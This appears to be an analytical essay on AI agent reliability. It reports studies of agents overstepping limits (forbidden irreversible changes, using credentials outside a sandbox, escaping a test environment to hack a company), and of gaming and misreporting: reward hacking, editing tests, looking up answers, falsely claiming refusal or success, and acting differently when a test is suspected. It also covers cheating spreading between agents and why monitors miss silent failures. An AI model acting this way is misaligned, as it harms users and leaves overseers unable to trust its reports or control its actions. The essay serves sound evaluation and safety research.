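On harder tasks, more of the failures are consistent. *Capable but Unreliable* analyses 22 models that each attempted 108 long tasks three times. The model always succeeded in 12.5% of model-task pairs, always failed in 65%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. The mixed pairs account for only about 15% of all failed runs. The share of failures that a retry might fix is higher, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time. The paper argues that greater capability alone can't make agents reliable, but most of the failures in its data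 were on tasks that the model failed in all three runs.

To find out why a model solves a task on some runs and fails it on others, the paper lists the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs on that task by models from other families. It treats these tools as the usual path to a solution. The model's successful runs kept closer to this list than its failed runs on the same task did. The difference wasn't detectable halfway through the run and became significant only at the three-quarter mark. After an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

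The paper's interpretation is that chance pushes the agent off the path and each wrong step then makes the next more likely. That may be right, but the causation could also run the other way. An agent that has already made some other mistake will probably try tools that successful runs never need, and these calls would also appear late in the run. The proposed remedy, restarting runs that have strayed, works under either interpretation because unusual calls only have to be a warning sign. The paper estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting is harder once the agent has done something difficult to undo, such as cancelling a flight.

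### What has become more reliable

To look for improvement over time, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times.

Calibration and compliance with the airline's rules both clearly improved. An agent is well calibrated if, when it says it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

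Consistency barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, even with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still make two runs diverge. Agents got better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA. An agent can be well calibrated and still bad at this, for example if it succeeds 70% of the time and always says it is 70% confident.

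The surprising result is that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Their measure provides another possible reason. They define outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²,

where p_t is the observed success rate on task t. Always failing a task scores 1, as does always solving it, and solving it half the time scores 0. Model A from the earlier example scores 1 and model B scores 0.36. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore loses all its consistency on that task, and gets it back only by improving further.

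The group's public results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page include an agent that succeeds 32% of the time and has a consistency score of 0.69, and another that succeeds 65% of the time but scores only 0.31. These figures imply that the first agent would succeed twice in a row on about a fifth of the tasks and the second on more than two fifths, so the second is still the better choice for someone who wants dependable results. The most accurate agent on the page, at 83%, also has the highest consistency score, 0.77.

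### Damage on some runs only

Occasional failures matter more when they do harm that nobody can undo. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, introduces AgentRelBench to measure such failures. It gives agents 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Every run starts with a fresh database, and afterwards a program compares the final database with the original. A run counts as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside the scope of the task, so merely failing to do the task doesn't count.

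In the main task, a change to the company's IT systems needs approval from an advisory board, and the agent should stop and wait for it. The study covers 2,128 runs by nine models, which Khurdi puts in rough order of capability:

| Model | Tasks with damage, of 20 | Damaging runs on the approval task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | not given |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | not given |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3 | 4 of 16 |
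| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | 12 of 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 4 of 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5 of 32 |

The number of tasks with damage falls from seven to one, which supports the view that stronger models simply fail less. Opus also had more runs than most of the other models, so it had more chances to do damage on other tasks. On the approval task itself, however, the rates don't decline steadily. Khurdi doesn't rank the models by these rates because different providers served them.

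No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs in 16. A company that tests an agent once on each task can easily see a clean run on a task where the agent sometimes does damage. On the approval task, 27 of Opus's 32 runs were clean, so a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, compared with 25% for Llama-3.3-70B. Opus's figure is higher because it does damage less often, which also makes the damage harder to find by testing.

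Khurdi acknowledges several limits of the study. The tasks were meant to produce damage on some runs and not others, so they can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary work. The models differ in family and training as well as strength. The two Claude models were an exploratory addition to the planned study, and the 95% interval for Opus's damage rate runs from 5% to 33%. Among the three models in the confirmatory part of the study, only five pairings of a model with a task produced any damage, which is too few to support the claim that no task fails every time.

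In another kind of silent failure the study found, Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. This happened in 12 of its 16 runs on the approval task, and anyone reading the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe. Khurdi had hoped to make this the main finding, but set a rule in advance to drop it if other models didn't behave the same way, and they mostly didn't. False claims of refusal appeared in none of GPT-OSS-120B's 12 damaging runs, one of DeepSeek-V3.2's four, and none of Opus's five. In this respect, the damage done by Opus, the strongest model, was easier to see than Llama's.

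A database check misses damage to fields it doesn't cover. The original benchmark's program checked the status of the change and whether the incident had been reopened. On the approval task, the three confirmatory models did damage in 20 runs. In 18 of those, they altered other fields, such as the description or the implementation plan, and the program scored all 18 as successes.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

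Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the errors that remain in stronger models are mostly the same mistake repeated or mostly random. They borrow a standard result from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between runs. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 if its errors are all inconsistent.

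For a task that an agent simply passes or fails, the formula is easy to work out. With a chance of success p, the error is 1 − p, which splits into a systematic part, (1 − p)², and an inconsistent part, p(1 − p). Averaging these over tasks gives the following for models A and B. *ShellBench* publishes enough figures to do the same for its agents:

| | Failed runs | Systematic part | Inconsistent part | Inconsistent, share of failures |
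|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 20% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| *ShellBench*, average | 55.6% | 44.6% | 11.0% | 20% |
| *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 28.7% | 8.8% | 23% |

Inconsistent failures make up a slightly larger share of Astra's failures than average, but a smaller percentage of all its runs. Both parts of the error are smaller. Error-incoherence is also a share of failures, so it can rise while inconsistent failures become rarer. On a single pass-or-fail task, it equals the success rate, p, so it rises with any improvement.

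The clearest pattern Hägele and colleagues found was that a model's errors were more inconsistent the more it reasoned or the more actions it took. This held on multiple-choice questions and on bug repairs from SWE-bench. It also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate. The same model may therefore fail more inconsistently on longer jobs.

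The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy multiple-choice questions became more systematic as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were still more accurate on every group of questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

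Hägele and colleagues predict from this that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like a machine pursuing the wrong goal. The evidence for agents is thin, because the results on size come from multiple-choice questions and the artificial search problem, while the SWE-bench results are about length. The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers, and they acknowledge that systematic error could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

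In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) tested three models as coding agents, running each model five times on each of ten SWE-bench tasks. Mehta attributed 71% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures to the same wrong assumption repeated in every run of a task. Claude failed only 21 of its 50 runs, so the 71% is about 15 runs, or three tasks.

A later and larger version, *Confident and Wrong* (2026), has 50 tasks and four models. It counts the failed runs on tasks where the agent submitted a repair all five times and was wrong all five times. Multiplying by each model's failure rate gives the last column:

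| Model | Runs solved | Repeated wrong repairs, share of failures | Repeated wrong repairs, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 68% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 80% | 66% |

With more tasks, Claude's share drops from 71% to 40%. Claude, the strongest model, makes far fewer repeated wrong repairs than Llama, the weakest, both as a share of failures and over all runs. Gemini makes the fewest, partly because it often submits nothing. In all five runs of one task, Gemini read the same files repeatedly until it hit the 250-step limit, which is also a systematic failure but one that is easy to notice.

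In one repeated failure, the correct repair was to remove a conversion that the software applied to certain data. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning in every run, and GPT-5 made the same mistake. Asking the models to explain the bug before editing barely changed how many bugs they fixed. Mehta describes the wrong repairs for a given task as nearly identical, which is a bit strong, since Claude's had an average word-level overlap of only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. On eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed every run. Some of the repeated failures may be due to faulty tests rather than the agents, since a test that rejects correct repairs also produces repeated failures, and OpenAI's audit found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified.

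These results don't contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, which is mainly about how the mix changes with size and length. A model's failures can be mostly systematic and still become less so as it improves. But the results do matter for anyone who hopes to catch errors by running an agent twice and comparing the runs. Mehta tested this in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, using 8,000 runs on questions that require looking up several facts. When an agent took nearly the same steps in each run, 82% to 87% of its answers were right, compared with 41% to 65% when its steps varied a lot. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but more than one in eight of the consistent answers were still wrong.

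Retrying doesn't always make up for complications in an agent's environment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added everyday complications to tasks, such as an email in which an acquaintance asks for something the user doesn't want, or a tool that fails without indicating whether it made the change. The strongest models became less consistent under these conditions. For 12 of the 13 models that had four attempts, the best of four with all the complications was worse than a single attempt without them. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 44% for the best of four with the complications and 93% for a single attempt without them.

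## Failures that only a capable model can commit

Many agent failures happen because the agent isn't good enough at its task. For example, it misreads a fare rule or submits the same wrong repair in every run. An agent can also fail by skillfully doing something nobody wanted it to do.

One failure of this kind is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the measure used to judge it without doing what was asked. If the airline judges its agent by how many cases it closes, the agent may close cases without solving them. Another is exceeding permissions to finish a task. For example, refunds above $500 may need a supervisor's approval, while the supervisor's password is in a file that the agent can read. When the refund tool blocks such a refund, a weaker agent hands the case to staff, who see the failure. A stronger one might find the password and issue the refund, which satisfies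 the customer and triggers no alert.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "reward hacking" broadly enough to cover both examples. Sometimes the score itself is flawed, and the designers have to change what they reward. In other cases the score is reasonable but the environment leaves a way around the task, and the designers have to block it. The paper calls the boundary between these cases fuzzy because the scoring rules and the restrictions together define the task.

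Both failures require some competence, just as an agent must make a valid tool call to carry out a forbidden cancellation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. In CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, the security specialist Katie Moussouris said of them, "Because they're capable of hacking, they will turn to hacking". Her explanation assumes that models able to hack are also willing to, which isn't always true. The competence needed also depends on the shortcut, since guessing an answer takes almost none and breaking into another company's servers takes a lot.

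Whether a newer model would prevent the airline's failure depends on the cause. If the old model interpreted the policy correctly but cancelled the economy ticket anyway, a model that interprets the policy more accurately won't help.

### An agent that looks up the answers

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) inspected the logs of agents on several benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, and looked up the answers instead of solving their tasks.

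Looking up a benchmark's published answers is not clearly a failure, since finding a published answer is good research when a user has a real question. It mainly harms people who read the benchmark score as a measure of ability. By contrast, a program that just returns the outputs its tests check for is useless to the person who asked for it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating in a way that would cover the lookup. Its definition, as quoted in National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*, includes out-of-scope actions as well as forbidden ones, if the agent uses them to take a shortcut that the task should not permit. If cheating required breaking a rule, the lookup would count only if someone had banned it.

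Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and found that an explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%, often by searching for published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the agents that stopped may have previously thought that searching was allowed, but those that still cheated under the strictest prompt had been told it was forbidden.

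The lookup also shows that inability and unwanted ability can both contribute to the same failure. An agent may look for the answers because it can't solve the task, and find them because it searches well. In the airline tasks, Kapoor and colleagues also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. The booking alone doesn't show whether an agent confused two cards or used one that it knew the customer hadn't approved.

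### From simulations to language models

Researchers first saw reward hacking in simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four simulated environments for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. In each, the reward the agent received (the proxy) differed somewhat from what the designers wanted (the true reward). The researchers then made agents more capable in four ways, including using larger models, training for longer and giving the agent finer control over its actions.

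More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, agents past a capability threshold switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply. Someone who had tested only agents below the threshold would have had no warning of this drop.

According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in only five of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues tried. Each of their agents learned a single simulated environment, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

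By 2025, language models were showing this behaviour on software tasks. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by accessing an existing answer. METR had already tried the tasks on people and other agents to make the tasks robust to cheating. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. METR concluded that the models weren't misunderstanding the request.

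Telling a model what the user wants may therefore not be enough. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a comparison of prompts on one task. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

### Rates in 2026

ImpossibleBench makes cheating easy to recognise by putting one wrong expected value in the visible tests for each programming problem (Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). A correct program fails that test, so a program that passes was almost certainly written to match the wrong value. An honest agent can submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

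Later benchmarks offer shortcuts on tasks that agents could also do honestly:

- *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven frontier agents took them in 57.1% of runs, often while recognising that the result was invalid. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.
- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks of several steps in which they could skip a check or tamper with the evaluation. Rates for 13 models ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
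- CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, hides a file with the answer in tasks of ten kinds and doesn't expressly forbid its use, according to Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5.

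These rates aren't comparable, because each benchmark offers different temptations. Channel 24 reports that even within CheatBench, an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, cheated on 5% of the games but on every task that involved writing reports or answering knowledge questions. In another case, a Claude Opus model found another agent's finished calculations after failing seven times to design a protein. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file.

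AISI's own study allows a better comparison by strength, because it gave five frontier models the same cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the variation to how developers trained the models. However, all five models were strong, so the study can't show whether much weaker ones cheat less.

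In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measure reward hacking as the gap between coding agents' pass rates on visible tests and on hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passes nearly all the visible tests, but smaller models do worse on the hidden ones. By this measure, smaller models reward hack more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the failure required a capable model. But a weak agent could work honestly on each feature and still fail to make the features work together, so at least part of the small models' gap may be due to inability.

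Successful cheating also distorts the measured effect of a model upgrade. In Kouremetis's study, agents given the ordinary prompt passed 41.5% of runs, but only 26.1% without cheating. Checking only the answers would therefore give a failure rate of 58.5%, although agents failed to solve the task honestly in 73.9% of runs. If a weaker model fails a task and a stronger one passes it by cheating, a comparison of their scores would count the failure as removed.

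### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each of these benchmarks tests one agent at a time. Vaid placed agents in teams, gave them problems from ImpossibleBench, and explicitly told them not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest submissions.

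Some of the difference came from the instructions. Team members had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 solitary agents (44%) to cheat. When the record also showed a single accepted cheat, the rate rose to 96%.

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may work as permission, since agents often mentioned it in their reasoning, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also gives agents a working method, which would explain why 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. If so, an agent needs less competence to cheat once a teammate has shown it how.

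The effect also appeared in two open models with about 8 billion parameters, so it wasn't confined to strong models. In the GPT-5.6 family, the stronger terra was less susceptible than luna, though its cheating rate still rose from 17% to 58% after it saw one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

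In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly before the system had accepted a cheat. Once it had, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

A company that tested luna alone would have recorded 7% and missed all of this. It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged their cheating more than it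 caused it.

### The argument that capability creates failures

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains much of the argument for expecting more of these failures as models improve. It needs four premises:

1. Tests and permissions have gaps that let an agent score well, or finish, in ways that the user doesn't want.
2. Stronger models can find and use more of these gaps.
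3. Models tend to use the gaps they find, because training rewarded results.
4. Stronger models keep meeting tasks on which a gap is easier than honest work.

If all four hold, stronger models will fail in these ways more often.

The models METR tested found loopholes even in tasks designed to prevent cheating, but developers can close many of them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing success on the tasks.

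It is also hard to dispute that stronger models can use more gaps, but they may not use more in practice. Weak models can take many of the same shortcuts, and a model that can do the task honestly has less need for them.

The claim about training has some support. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of runs, while a related model without the same reinforcement learning cheated in 0.6%. But training can presumably reduce cheating too, which seems to be the weakest point in the argument. Some recent models have low cheating rates, which shows that a strong model doesn't have to use every gap it could find.

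Whether stronger models keep needing shortcuts depends on what people ask of them. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can solve the task honestly. Users tend to give stronger models harder tasks, so an agent could stay near the limit of what it can do honestly however much it improves.

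A stronger agent could exceed its permissions less often and still do more damage in total. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places.

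### What training can change

The main counterargument is that developers can train these failures out. The best evidence is the system card (a report on a model's tests) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

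The last column of the table comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). It shows the share of transcripts from a separate behavioural audit in which a model's internal activity suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this affected a choice.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files, of sandbox scenarios | Test awareness affected a choice, of audit transcripts |
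|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | not given |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | not given |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The rate fell by a factor of nearly seven between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, while capability rose. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* estimates that the gain on Anthropic's index nearly doubles the chance of success at a given task. So a stronger model doesn't have to exceed its permissions more often, and better training is the most natural explanation for the drop. The table doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, and the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could easily be due to chance.

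In April 2026, Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems less than any earlier Claude model, according to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of its system card. On tasks that involved operating a computer, with a prompt against cheating, its rate was 3.8%, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks.

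The sandbox figures are stress-test rates. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so a well-behaved agent had to fail them. The figures don't imply that an airline's agent would misuse credentials in 3% of customer conversations, or in 39% with Mythos 5. In a September 2026 document that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its monitoring found actions such as disabling checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate isn't directly comparable to the sandbox figures, because one scenario may contain many completions.

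Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four serious cases outside the sandbox tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many from training and testing, found no other cases as severe.

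### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In an earlier AISI test, Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in similar situations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

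Awareness alone doesn't explain the sandbox results very well. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score, but Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files more than six times as often. This comparison is limited because the awareness scores come from different tests, and two equally suspicious models may react differently. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

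*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study of planted opportunities for misbehaviour, finds that models typically misbehave less when they are aware of a test, with exceptions. But in AISI's incident, suspicion of a test may have made the model's behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

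A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect. The experiment tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, and Fable 5.1 on a task with a planted shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with the statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

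The newer model cheated two fifths less than the older one without the line mentioning a test, and seven eighths less with it. Both the reply and the rejoinder therefore seem partly right. The newer model improved even without the line, though it may have suspected a test anyway, and the line made the improvement look much larger. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison also rests on one task, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheats on it.

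On peralice's benchmark overall, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 improved mainly by taking fewer planted shortcuts. It still seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Cheating rates also vary with the test, as Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench and never in Vaid's experiments.

The grader flagged several of Fable's runs as cheating. At first, peralice thought the grader was wrong, because Fable's account of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had reported, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

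## How many failures detectors miss after an upgrade

A deployed agent's tasks don't come with known correct answers, so nobody counts the failures its detectors miss. That number depends on how good the detectors are and which kinds of failure the agent produces. An upgrade changes the mix of failures, so it can change the number missed even if the detectors stay the same.

### Recall by failure mode

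A detector's recall is the fraction of failed runs that it flags, and its precision is the fraction of flagged runs that really failed. Recall can differ between failure modes. Let r_i be the fraction of failures in mode i that the detector flags. With f_i as the rate of that mode over all runs, s_i as its share of failures and F as the total failure rate, overall recall is

R = Σ s_i r_i.

This is an average of the separate recalls, weighted by shares, so it changes when the mix changes. The missed-failure rate, meaning failed runs that the detector doesn't flag divided by all runs, is

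M = Σ f_i (1 − r_i) = F (1 − R).

Suppose the airline's detector catches 95% of loud failures and 20% of silent ones. The old model fails loudly in 30% of runs and silently in 10%. A new model cuts loud failures to 5%, and silent failures either rise to 15% or fall to 8%:

| Of all runs, except recall | Old model | New model, silent failures up | New model, silent failures down |
|---|---|---|---|
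| Loud failures | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Silent failures | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| All failures | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| Failures caught | 30.5% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Recall | 76% | 39% | 49% |
| Failures missed | 9.5% | 12.3% | 6.7% |

If silent failures increase, the airline misses more failures than before, even though the total halves. If silent failures decrease, recall still falls sharply, but the airline misses about 30% fewer failures. So a fall in recall doesn't show that an upgrade has made things worse.

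The same goes for precision. If the detector also flags 5% of successful runs, its precision falls from 91% to 66% in the first case and to 59% in the second, which is the better upgrade. Because failures are rarer after either upgrade, false alarms make up a larger share of the runs the detector flags.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges in a live transaction system, argues for using a judge's measured miss rate to correct an agent's reported quality, not just reporting the two together. That is sensible, but the airline would have to measure the miss rate again after the upgrade. If it divided the 7.8% of runs with caught failures by the old recall of 76%, it would estimate that 10% of runs fail, when the true figure in the first case is 20%.

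### The break-even condition

If recall for each mode stays the same, an upgrade increases missed failures only if

(1 − r_S) × (rise in silent failures) > (1 − r_L) × (fall in loud failures),

where r_S and r_L are the recalls for silent and loud failures. In the example, loud failures fall by 25 percentage points. The detector was missing 5% of those, or 1.25 points. Each extra point of silent failures adds 0.8 points of missed ones, so the two effects cancel when silent failures rise by about 1.6 points, to 11.6% of runs. If silent failures merely stay at 10%, the airline misses slightly fewer failures than before.

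A study that reports only overall recall can use an equivalent condition:

(1 − R_new) / (1 − R_old) > F_old / F_new.

Undetected failures increase after an upgrade only if the fraction of failures the detector misses grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. In the first case, that fraction grows from 24% to 61%, a factor of 2.6, while the failure rate falls by a factor of 2.

The detector may also become worse at catching silent failures. If silent failures stayed at 10% of runs, the detector's recall on them would have to fall from 20% to 7.5% for missed failures to return to 9.5% of runs. If silent failures fell to 8% of runs, missed failures would total only 8.3% even if the detector caught none of the silent ones.

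### The argument for rising undetected failure

The argument that upgrades increase undetected failure usually has three premises:

1. Detectors catch a smaller fraction of silent failures than of loud ones.
2. Upgrades remove loud failures faster than silent ones.
3. Detectors don't get much better at catching silent failures.

These premises imply that overall recall falls, but the last column of the table shows that they don't imply a rise in missed failures. That conclusion also requires the number of silent failures not to fall, a premise that people usually leave unstated. Strictly, the number has to rise past the break-even point, or silent failures have to become harder to catch.

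The second premise often holds, as it did for stalls and wrong values in *SheetMind*, but not always. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, forbidden airline changes fell about as fast as failures in general. The first and third premises are about detectors and need different evidence.

### Model judges and false success

The largest study of how well detectors catch false success is by Advani, who examined 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended in a false claim of success and 44% in an admission or a transfer to a human. The rest were ambiguous. The mix depended heavily on the domain:

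| Domain | Failures, of all runs | False success, share of failures | False success, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22% | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 22% | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, which may expose a false claim before the conversation ends. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it had just 15 false successes, so Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

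The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because these are shares of each model's failures, they don't show which model made the most false claims. Qwen's written reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had.

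Advani then used five prompts to ask five language models whether the agent had completed the task. The best combination of model and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help.

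The judges rated runs as more complete when the closing message used phrases such as "has been processed", whatever had happened. With all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, they also rated failure as more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely reported success. This directly supports the first premise, at least for these judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and are now old.

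Much simpler detectors did better. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in labelled runs, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than the simplest of these classifiers.

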